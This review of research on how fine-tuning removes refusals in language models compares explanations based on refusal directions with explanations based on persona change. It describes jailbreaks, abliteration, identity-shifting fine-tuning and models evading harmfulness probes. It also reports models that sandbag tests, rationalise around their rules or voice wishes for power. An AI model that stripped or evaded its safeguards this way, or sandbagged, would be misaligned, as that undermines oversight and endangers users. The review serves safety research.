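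Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked the refusal cone as they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Their detailed measurements come from a method that freezes the weights and trains small edits to the activations.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of harmful requests with the original cone's directions | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Strength of the activation along those directions, relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.68 |
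| Drift of the cone's directions from their original position | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Share of the training update that falls along those directions | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% |

The changes were gradual and roughly parallel. The drift score is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions, so a drift of 0.31 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69. Harmful requests originally activated the cone's four directions about equally, but afterwards one direction accounted for 46 percent of the activity on average.

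The alignment scores suggest that these directions represent more than refusal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri define alignment as the length of an activation's projection onto the four directions, divided by the activation's full length. A score of 0.91 means that about 83 percent of the activation's squared length lay in four of the model's 4,096 dimensions. That leaves only about 17 percent for everything else the model must represent about a request. The four directions may partly capture something common to all requests. Measuring alignment on harmless requests would test this.

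Penalizing training updates along the cone's directions gives stronger evidence that damage to the cone caused the harmful answers than correlation alone, which doesn't establish cause. With a moderate penalty, the attack success rate after training was 12 percent instead of 41. With the strongest penalty, it was 7 percent, the same as before training, but a score for ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. Movement along these directions therefore seems to contribute to the loss of refusals, at least when the training data are harmful.

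### Identity-shifting and harmless data

Most of these studies used harmful data, which teaches a model to write harmful answers as well as to stop refusing. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about identity-shifting and benign fine-tuning. None of them compared an abliterated model with one trained on the ten renaming examples. Other studies have measured the internal effects of each kind of fine-tuning separately.

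The best evidence on identity shifting comes from Leong and colleagues, who calculated a direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat as Arditi and colleagues did, by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This direction separated the two kinds of request about as well after training on the renaming examples as it did in the original model, but training on openly harmful examples made the separation much worse in the upper layers. Directional ablation removes this kind of separation, so the identity-shifted model looks more like Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-learning models than like an abliterated one, although the two studies used different models and measurements.

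Leong and colleagues also traced which parts of the network changed the first word of the answer. In the identity-shifted model, the upper layers strongly promoted words that begin a compliant answer, which outweighed the refusal signal from lower layers. The same happened in the model trained on harmful examples, but its middle layers also suppressed words such as "Sorry".

They also conclude that identity shifting moved the activations at right angles to the harmful direction, because harmful and harmless requests moved equally far. This does not follow, because both groups could have moved equally far along that direction. In the two-number example, moving both averages back 5 units along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ would put the harmful average at (2, 1), where the harmless average used to be. The two averages would be as far apart as before, but later layers might now treat a harmful request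 as a harmless one. To rule this out, researchers would need to report how far each group lies along the direction, as well as how well the direction separates them.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models on harmless reasoning problems and general dialogue. They recalculated the refusal direction during training and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and the drift was strong in the layers near the output. This timing matches Qi and colleagues' finding that most of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries came within the first ten updates.

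Du and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the activations' components along the original refusal direction away from their starting values. A mild penalty reduced the drift and the harmful answers without hurting performance on the new tasks, while a strong one reduced harmful answers further but interfered with learning. This supports their hypothesis that drift is one cause of the damage. However, fine-tuning probably moves many internal directions, and any penalty that holds a model near its original state may preserve some refusals. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated direction would show whether the effect is specific to the refusal direction.

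*RefusalGuard* provides less direct evidence about harmless data. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on word problems, medical questions or general instructions, attacks succeeded 33 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 to 5.5 percent when Asif and Mohammadi Amiri protected the refusal cone. But the unprotected models were trained with LoRA, while the protected ones used frozen weights and edits to activations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the training method, and the paper reports no measurements of the cone for these runs.

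Guo and colleagues examined a Llama-3.1 model with extra safety training before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They applied the network's final output step to the activation after each layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Before fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliant words in the late layers. Afterwards, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Leong and colleagues found a similar pattern after identity shifting. The result also agrees with Chhabra and colleagues' finding that a medical version of Llama-2 had lost only about a quarter of its refusal signal.

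To test for a causal role, Guo and colleagues copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. A figure this high is expected wherever the damage began, because the model computes its next word directly from this activation. The more useful result is that copying an earlier activation had less effect, so the fine-tuned model's later layers must have pushed the activation back toward compliance.

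So neither form of fine-tuning seems to work mainly by deleting the refusal direction. The results are still consistent with a broader version of the mechanism explanation, in which training changes how the last layers turn the refusal signal into words. They are also consistent with the character explanation, because a more compliant character would favor compliant openings even if the network still represented the old reasons to refuse.

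## Whether the fine-tuned model still recognizes harm

A model that fulfills a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and complied anyway. Refusal rates don't distinguish between these cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that the two cases call for different remedies. A developer has to reconnect recognition to refusal if recognition is intact, but needs more or better safety data if it is damaged.

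The refusal direction doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned model still recognizes harm, because it may represent harm as well as refusal. In most experiments that separate the two, the model still recognizes harm after fine-tuning. This makes general drift a less likely explanation, but it does little to distinguish a changed character from a disabled refusal mechanism.

### Two positions in the prompt

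A chat model receives the user's message inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the message to mark where the assistant's turn begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of these added tokens, which ends the prompt. They chose these positions because removing the added tokens significantly reduced refusals of harmful instructions.

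At each position, the team recorded the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then looked at the model's mistakes, where harm and refusal come apart. One of their scores for an activation $h$ amounts to

$$s(h) = \cos(h, C_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, C_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $C$ stands for one of the two groups. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful instructions.

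| Instruction | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Closer to refused harmful instructions | Closer to accepted harmless instructions |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Closer to accepted harmless instructions | Closer to refused harmful instructions |

The first position groups instructions by how harmful they are, and the second groups them by what the model goes on to do. The team acknowledges another way to read the second column. The model may have misjudged how harmful these instructions are by the end of the prompt, in which case the grouping would still reflect harm as the model assessed it.

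To test this, they calculated a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. They took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless instruction made the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions differ.

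The team therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognizing harm now meant giving an agreeable answer.

| Instruction | Usual answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
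| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The harmful instruction provides the better evidence. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No". Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that steering with the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. The test doesn't quite show that, because adding this direction makes "No" more likely whatever the model's judgment is. When a LessWrong reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, the team agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal.

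They also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. This could explain why Kabir and Tiganj needed only eight requests from one category to make a model comply with requests in many others. Training that weakens a shared refusal signal would affect every category, even if the model still represented each kind of harm separately.

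### After fine-tuning

Zhao, Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The training reversed the models' refusals but had "minimal impact" on their internal assessment of harm, as measured by which group an instruction's activation fell into. (One sentence in the team's forum summary has the tuned models viewing these instructions as harmless. It contradicts the paper's abstract and is presumably a slip.)

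The team also built a classifier, Latent Guard, that flags requests according to this internal grouping. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion, it was 75 percent accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. They report that fine-tuning left the signal the classifier relies on largely unchanged. In principle, a developer could therefore use a model's activations to catch harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

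According to the project's web page, fine-tuning had little effect on the internal refusal signal either. If so, the tuned models don't fit the pattern in the first table, where activations at the end of the prompt matched the model's behavior. A tuned model would still have the activations that used to precede a refusal, but it would then comply. Leong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues described something similar, in which the refusal signal survives but a stronger push toward compliance outweighs it.

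This experiment used openly harmful training data, which should be the hardest test of whether a model still recognizes harm. For identity shifting, the closest evidence still comes from Leong and colleagues, who found that the separation between harmful and harmless requests stayed intact in the renamed Llama-2. Their model trained on harmful examples also kept a clear separation in its middle layers, so whether recognition seems to survive harmful fine-tuning may depend on which layers researchers examine.

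*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which tests a defense for models that write code, seems to contradict Zhao, Huang and colleagues. Without the defense, harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of a refusal opening in five models from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. It also rotated their harmfulness directions by an average of 54.4 degrees (a cosine of about 0.58 with the original directions). The defense limited the rotation to 20.4 degrees.

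However, a direction can rotate without losing the information it carries. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed a small set of directions that represent moral content through the training of OLMo-3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, but a simple classifier could still identify moral content from the activations with 100 percent accuracy. A rotation of 54 degrees therefore shows that fine-tuning reorganized how the model represents harm, but it doesn't show whether the model became worse at distinguishing harm.

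*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) shows how this can mislead a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The study used a harmfulness probe as the training signal to fine-tune models that had never had a refusal mechanism or had had it removed by directional ablation. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to evade it and kept producing largely harmful text. Their activations moved across the probe's boundary but still differed between harmful and harmless content.

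Suppose a probe gives harmful text a score of 3 and harmless text a score of −3, and flags anything above 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the new scores are −2 and −8. The old probe now flags nothing, but the two scores are still 6 apart, so a probe with its boundary at −5 would separate them.

When the study retrained the probe as the model changed, harmful compliance fell substantially, though the model became somewhat less useful. The resulting models rarely refused outright and tended instead to interpret a harmful request innocently or change the subject. A newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer. So removing a model's refusal mechanism leaves enough information about harm to train safer behavior in another way. An old probe's failure on a fine-tuned model is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer recognizes harm,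 unless a new probe fails too.

### Recognition while the model writes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues measured recognition before the model had written anything. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to the answer itself in *HARC*. They ablated the refusal direction to obtain harmful answers, averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of those answers, and subtracted the average for harmless answers. They then measured this signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under three kinds of successful jailbreak prompt.

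| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

With PAIR, the model seems to have recognized the harm in the request only after it had started writing a compliant answer, and it continued to comply. CodeAttack is the exception, with a weaker signal. This may mean that the model recognized less of the harm, or that a direction derived from ordinary answers doesn't work well for answers written as code.

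The word "recognizes" may be too strong here. To continue a text about making a weapon, a network has to represent the text's topic, and the comparison with harmless answers would detect that topic whether or not the model also represented it as harmful.

Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 43.0 to 9.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it to 15.7 percent in Llama and 25.7 percent in Qwen. In Llama, linking the signals also lowered wrongful refusals on XSTest from 10.9 to 3.5 percent, while ordinary refusal training raised them to 23.9 percent. A model's existing ability to recognize harm seems to be a useful basis for refusal, and a more precise one than refusal examples alone.

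About 160 harmful training examples were enough to break the link again and defeat the defense. Otherwise, Chua and colleagues studied prompts and left the attacked models' weights unchanged, so their results don't show what happens inside a renamed model as it answers a harmful request. Applying the same measurement to such a model would be a simple extension.

### Persona and refusal as separate components

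Role-play is the prompt attack most like identity-shifting fine-tuning, since both have the model speak as someone else. The DAN role-play prompt suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place, so the persona may be no more than a weakened refusal signal.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested attacks on Falcon-Mamba-7B. This model passes information along in a running state instead of using attention, which most language models use to combine information from different tokens. Role-play prompts succeeded 81.5 percent of the time. Strengthening the refusal direction reduced this to 30.0 percent, and suppressing the persona as well reduced it to 17.5 percent. For attacks that dictate the start of the answer, strengthening refusal alone cut the success rate from 98.0 to 5.0 percent.

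The relation between persona and refusal differed in other architectures. The same two-part correction failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, in a different way on each. In Mistral-7B, a standard attention-based model, strengthening refusal alone did nothing against role-play. These results concern prompts, not fine-tuning, and they don't support a general rule even for prompts.

Zhong and Li provide related evidence from Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, where the compliant-persona direction had cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 with the refusal direction. Strengthening the persona nearly eliminated Llama's refusals. Then removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored the refusal rate to 96.8 percent, whereas removing a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6 percent. They conclude that the persona acts in the late layers, where it determines whether the model expresses a refusal signal computed in earlier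 layers.

The restoration is weaker evidence for that location than it seems, because Zhong and Li had added the persona direction at layer 20, and removing it at the same layer largely cancels their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, but it had not yet been added at that point. Better evidence is that strengthening refusal at layers 22 and 24, after the persona had been added, brought refusals back to 65.5 percent, while strengthening it at layer 14 brought back almost none.

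Two components can affect each other even when the cosine similarity between their directions is low. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that changing one direction can alter the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan et al., 2025) reports a role-playing component among the secondary directions that shape how a model represents refusal. Persona and refusal can therefore be separate and still interact, as the character explanation requires if the old refusal signal survives in a model that complies.

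One of Zhong and Li's measurements fits that explanation less well. They compared the compliant direction with an "assistant axis", the difference between activations on prompts that elicit the default assistant and on prompts that disrupt it. The cosine similarities were only 0.10 and 0.13. By this measure, a model can become far more compliant while remaining about as much the default assistant as before, which is more consistent with a change in one of the Assistant's traits than with its replacement by another character.

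### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a simple rule can extract a distinction from a model's activations, but whether that distinction is harm depends on the examples used to train and test the probe. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their probe on harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure and wording. It ranked the harmful prompt higher 99 percent of the time, while a classifier that used only surface features did so 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. But when they trained detectors only on plain prompts, the detectors for two standard models and for Zamba2 flagged every harmless prompt in a jailbreak template, because they had learned to respond to the template.

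An accurate probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm almost perfectly from a quantity that controls how much each token changes the running state, but holding that quantity constant left refusals unchanged. Steering experiments like the one by Zhao, Huang and colleagues are stronger evidence because they test how changing the signal affects the model's behavior. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its analysis of model internals because the analysis relied on a probe that no intervention had confirmed.

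Recognizing harm is also different from disapproving of it. Reblitz-Richardson calculated separate directions for refusing and for judging something morally wrong, both at the same token. In OLMo-3, their cosine similarity was 0.10, no higher than chance at that position. Removing the refusal direction eliminated refusals but barely changed the moral judgment score (0.73 versus 0.75). Swapping parts of the activations between matched requests showed that OLMo-3's refusals depended on a narrow harm signal and depended little on the model's broader moral representations. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this separation may not hold for every model.

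### What intact recognition rules out

A fine-tuned model's continued ability to recognize harm is evidence that it hasn't forgotten everything. It doesn't show that the effects of safety training survive, because models seem to learn much of the distinction between harmful and harmless before that training begins. In OLMo-3, the moral directions were already close to their final pre-training form after the first thousand steps (a cosine of 0.87), while the refusal direction was largely new in post-training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum report, found that harmfulness directions from late in pre-training could steer the finished chat model, though much less effectively than those from post-training. So a model could lose everything it learned in safety training and still recognize harm roughly as its base model did.

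If the fine-tuned model still recognizes harm, that fits two explanations about equally well: fine-tuning disabled a refusal mechanism, or it produced an obedient character who doesn't care about harm. Finding such recognition therefore shouldn't change anyone's view of which is more likely. We would expect recognition to disappear only if fine-tuning produced a character too naive to see the harm, and even then the network might represent the harm in order to write a convincingly naive answer.

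The difficulty is greater because harm is measured at the last token of the instruction, which belongs to the user's turn and comes before the template tokens that introduce the assistant. Harm represented there may be part of how the network processes the user's message, whichever persona answers it. The refusal signal appears at the template tokens, where a persona would begin to matter, but training could also have produced a narrow mechanism that acts there.

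Evidence that recognition still affects something other than refusal might distinguish between the two explanations. Examples include unprompted warnings in a harmful answer, or expressions of regret when someone asks the model about the answer afterwards. More accurate measurements of recognition won't distinguish between them.

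## Testing whether a new character has formed

Asking a model about a harmful answer it just gave can provide evidence about its character that refusal rates and probes can't. A model whose refusal process is disabled should say that it shouldn't have answered, while a model with a new character should find nothing wrong with the answer.

The best evidence of this kind comes from helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with every request. Researchers use them to measure dangerous abilities that an ordinary model would refuse to demonstrate. After simple training against refusals, these models often still express the old assistant's values, which supports the mechanism explanation. But they also change in ways that have little to do with refusing, which suggests some change of character.

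### Existing helpful-only models

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis, Roger and colleagues, 2026) tested five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

To test for regret, the team sent the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and then questioned them about their answers. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disavowed those answers as inappropriate. The team concludes that these models probably hadn't learned helpful-only behavior very deeply.

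A reader of the team's forum post took the regret as a sign that refusal is a surface habit. One of the authors replied that it suggested something closer to the reverse, with *not refusing* as the surface habit, since these models go back to stating their old values when questioned. The two then agreed on a view close to the mechanism explanation, that whether a model refuses may be shallow while something like a sense of ethics lies deeper.

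Regret could also be flattery, since a user who questions an answer may seem to disapprove of it. The study found that most of the models validated users' delusions, so they may tend to agree with users in general. But the models that validated delusions didn't consistently express regret. Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and the abliterated Qwen all validated delusions, and of these the study reports frequent regret only for Jinx.

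The abliterated model didn't stand out for expressing regret, though the mechanism explanation might seem to predict that it would do so as often as any other model. One possible reason is that ablation acts on every token, including those in the reply to the follow-up question. Writing "I should not have helped" may depend on the same direction as writing "I cannot help". If so, an abliterated model's lack of regret doesn't show that it has a new character.

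The team also used a system prompt to instruct the models to refuse harmful requests. Most still complied with the harmful requests, although they could follow other system prompts. A wholly obedient character would refuse when instructed to, so this result suggests what the team calls "broken refusal mechanisms". It isn't strong evidence, because Kabir and Tiganj found that two models with the same direction removed responded quite differently to a safety instruction.

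Sonnet 4.5, and to some extent Opus 4.5, also still declined some StrongREJECT requests. A character committed to helping with everything would have no reason to refuse, but incomplete training would leave some refusals whether or not a new character had formed.

The evidence for a change of character comes from questions unrelated to harmful requests. On eight open-ended questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment, Jinx often gave severely misaligned answers, such as wishing for world domination. Sonnet 4 gave such answers much more rarely, and usually wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. We would expect that wish from a character that values helping above all else.

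The abliterated Qwen also showed some misalignment on several evaluations. It had not been trained on examples of a compliant speaker, so removing a direction can apparently affect other traits without any new evidence about who is speaking. Arditi and colleagues saw a milder effect when ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores. Some broader misalignment is therefore compatible with the mechanism explanation.

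Ablation seems to have removed Qwen's refusals on questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, but left the underlying views in place. Qwen models avoid these questions either by refusing or by answering with the government's framing. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21 percent of them and gave the government's framing for 72.5 percent. The abliterated version refused none and gave the government's framing for 96.5 percent.

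### Simple anti-refusal training

Developers haven't published how they trained most of these models, so Khursheed, Sosis and colleagues trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They first trained each model to imitate answers that comply with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

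The resulting models very often expressed regret when questioned, and they rarely refused when prompted to. The trained Haiku described refusing as part of its values, although it no longer refused. These results fit the mechanism explanation well, because a character that had come to accept harmful requests would have no reason to claim to value refusing.

But the models also became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training continued. Haiku was subtly misaligned. It often expressed a wish for greater capabilities and only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer unprompted. The size of the effect also depended on which model wrote the harmful answers in the training data, even when the requests were identical. If training had only disabled refusal, the source of the answers should have mattered less.

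Many helpful-only models also became less warm. In one test, a user describes a hardship, such as a breakup or a bereavement, and then asks about something unrelated. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy before helping, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. The character explanation predicts this kind of change. The mechanism explanation might also account for it, because sympathy usually comes at the start of an answer, and training on answers that begin directly could displace it along with the refusals. A system prompt that emphasized compassion partly restored the warmth.

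To check that fine-tuning in general wasn't causing the side effects, the team replaced the anti-refusal data with a harmless dataset of the same size and repeated the imitation stage. Harmful compliance stayed low, and no severe misalignment appeared. The side effects therefore seem to come from the anti-refusal examples.

Refusals survived in Khursheed, Sosis and colleagues' control, which shows that benign fine-tuning doesn't always weaken them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which a hundred harmless examples removed most refusals, because those results depended heavily on the model and the training method, and LoRA often prevented the loss. But because refusals survived, the control can't show what happens to a model's character when benign fine-tuning does weaken them.

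The team also trained base models, which had never had safety training. After learning to follow instructions from harmless mathematics conversations alone, some of them often refused harmful requests. This favors the persona selection model, since learning to act as an assistant seems to have led them to refuse. The base models may instead have read many chatbot conversations during pre-training and copied the refusals in them. Anti-refusal training often made base models more misaligned than it made models that already had safety training. The earlier safety training may have stabilized traits that the new training didn't directly oppose.

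### Training on a written character

Khursheed, Sosis and colleagues next tried to create a helpful-only character deliberately. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how such a model behaves and why, and added conversations about it to the training data. In a second version, they also trained the models on many synthetic documents based on the constitution, between the imitation stage and the reinforcement learning.

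| Test | Existing helpful-only models | Simple anti-refusal training | Constitution added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret when questioned | Often in Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 | Very often | Less often, and very rarely with the documents |
| Obedience to a prompt that asks for refusals | Mostly low | Low | Higher |
| Leftover refusals | Some in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Few | Few |
| Broad misalignment | Often severe in Jinx, rare in Sonnet 4 | Some, growing during training | Less |
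| Validation of delusions | Common | Present | Still common |

This comparison is the best evidence that simple anti-refusal training doesn't produce a coherent new character. If it did, adding documents that describe that character should have changed little. But the models trained with the documents complied with harmful requests and also stood by their answers, usually saying they had no feelings or ethical qualms about them.

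However, the models were partly trained on the behaviors being tested. The constitution included an instruction to obey prompts that call for refusals, and the added conversations covered the kinds of question used in the tests. The team acknowledges that it had to specify such behaviors one by one because they didn't follow from a general description. A model's endorsement of its answers can therefore be limited to the kinds of case it was trained on, just as the answers themselves can be.

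The new character was also incomplete. When asked whether it tries to refuse harmful requests, the Haiku model trained on documents sometimes said yes, but attributed this to developers' instructions rather than its own morals. When asked whether it had been trained to be harmless or helpful-only, it often chose harmless. The models trained on documents also underperformed on purpose more often in an arithmetic test where a high score would interfere with a goal, so a more coherent character wasn't safer in every respect.

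Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model's misalignment may appear only when a prompt contains a cue from its training data. To check for this, the team gave the models harmful requests and then asked them about power-seeking. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed well below that of other helpful-only models. The team also searched informally for other cues but found none that consistently triggered misalignment.

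The team also looked for signs of regret inside the models. It trained probes on stories about different emotions, then compared the Qwen3-30B-A3B models' activations during harmful answers with those during matched harmless ones. The "guilty" and "desperate" probes activated more on harmful answers than on harmless ones, but generally less than probes for positive states such as "calm". This gap between harmful and harmless answers was about as large in the constitutional models as in the simple anti-refusal model. So the constitution greatly changed what the models said about their harmful answers, but had much less effect on how they distinguished those answers from harmless ones while writing them. The regret may therefore be mostly a learned way of talking about harm.

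### Training against a written character

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did nearly the opposite. They taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution that forbids harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers when a request was rewritten as a mathematics problem and penalize them when the same request was worded plainly.

On rewritten requests the models hadn't seen, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models with the constitution had reached only 60 percent by then, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm showed about the same early delay, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

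The models differed more in their reasoning. The models with the constitution gave 92 percent of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Putting the constitution back in the prompt didn't bring the harmfulness rate close to its starting level.

Neither explanation of lost refusals fits this pattern well. A model whose refusal process had stopped working wouldn't need an argument for complying, and neither would a character that didn't care about harm. The models seem to have kept their rules and learned to interpret them more narrowly. This makes some sense, because the training still rewarded refusals of plainly worded requests.

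Other traits changed unevenly. The constitution also included a preference for American companies, which often weakened even though it was unrelated to harm. Lying barely increased in the models with the constitution compared with the original gpt-oss-20b. Reinforcement learning can therefore change some parts of a trained character while leaving others mostly unchanged, so testing only one trait could be misleading about the whole.

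### How far to trust a model's description of itself

The trained Haiku's claim to value refusals matters only if models usually describe themselves differently once their character has changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both of which cause emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the effect with correct answers or secure code.

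They scored how harmful each model's answers were, how often it chose harmful options when asked about its intentions, and how harmful it rated itself. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows their averages across the three sizes.

| Measure | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
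| Stated harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on all three. When fine-tuning made the models broadly harmful, they also rated themselves as more harmful, even without being shown their own answers. This differs from the helpful-only models that disavowed their harmful answers. If we treat emergent misalignment as a change of persona, the contrast suggests that simple anti-refusal training changes the persona less.

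The repaired trivia models, however, show why relying on self-description is risky. Their self-ratings fell to 0.14 and their scores for stated intentions fell almost to zero, but their answers still scored 0.43 for harmfulness. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, a model can go back to describing itself as the old assistant did before its behavior has fully recovered.

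Models are also poor at reporting a change in their own safety. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied 213 publicly shared fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. Many had learned tasks unrelated to safety, so any loss of refusals in those models was a side effect. The team measured how each model's answers had changed for each category of harmful request, then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

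In the main comparison, the Qwen models were right 12.9 percent of the time and the Gemma models 29.4 percent, while random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Scores that low suggest that the models gave the same answer regardless of what happened. The Qwen models' macro-F1 score (an average of accuracy scores for the three possible answers) was 9.5, close to the score of about 8 that a model would get if it always gave one answer and was right 12.9 percent of the time.

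Yoshida and colleagues then trained small add-on modules to help the models report such changes. The best module raised accuracy to 72.6 percent for Qwen and 60.6 percent for Gemma on fine-tuned models that weren't in its training data. A simple probe of the activations reached 66.4 percent for Qwen and 50.9 percent for Gemma. The networks therefore contained information about the change, but the models didn't use it when simply asked.

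This test differs slightly from the one the helpful-only models took, because a model has to compare itself with an earlier version to say how it has changed, but not to say what it values. But the result is a reason to doubt a model's statement that it still refuses harmful requests. The model may have learned to say this about itself during safety training, and fine-tuning may have included nothing that would change it. The mechanism explanation predicts this leftover statement, but so does a version of the character explanation in which the new character hasn't learned to describe itself.

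### The Assistant Axis and persona vectors

Activation measurements might detect a changed persona without relying on the model's statements. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for an activation direction that distinguishes the default assistant from other characters.

They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions. That gave 1,200 answers for each role. After discarding answers that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers to get $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{default}}$. The Assistant Axis is the difference

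$$\mathbf{a} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$$

where $R$ is the number of roles that the model fully played. An activation's position along $\mathbf{a}$ indicates how much the model is acting as its usual assistant.

The axis also matches the direction along which the roles vary most, which has evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was close to one end of this direction, but not close to an end of any of the next nine directions of greatest variation.

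Without steering, prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time. Moving activations toward the Assistant end of the axis reduced that rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected the request to something harmless. Outright refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models.

Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler method that acts only when the position along the axis drops below a normal minimum $\tau$. If the minimum is 5, the method raises the position from 3 to 5 but leaves a position of 7 unchanged. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without reducing general ability.

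These results make the Assistant Axis a promising way to test the character explanation, but it has two weaknesses. It measures how far a model is from the default assistant without showing which character has replaced it. In Qwen, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the default assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers. Position along the axis also accounts for only roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in later harmful answers, based on correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models.

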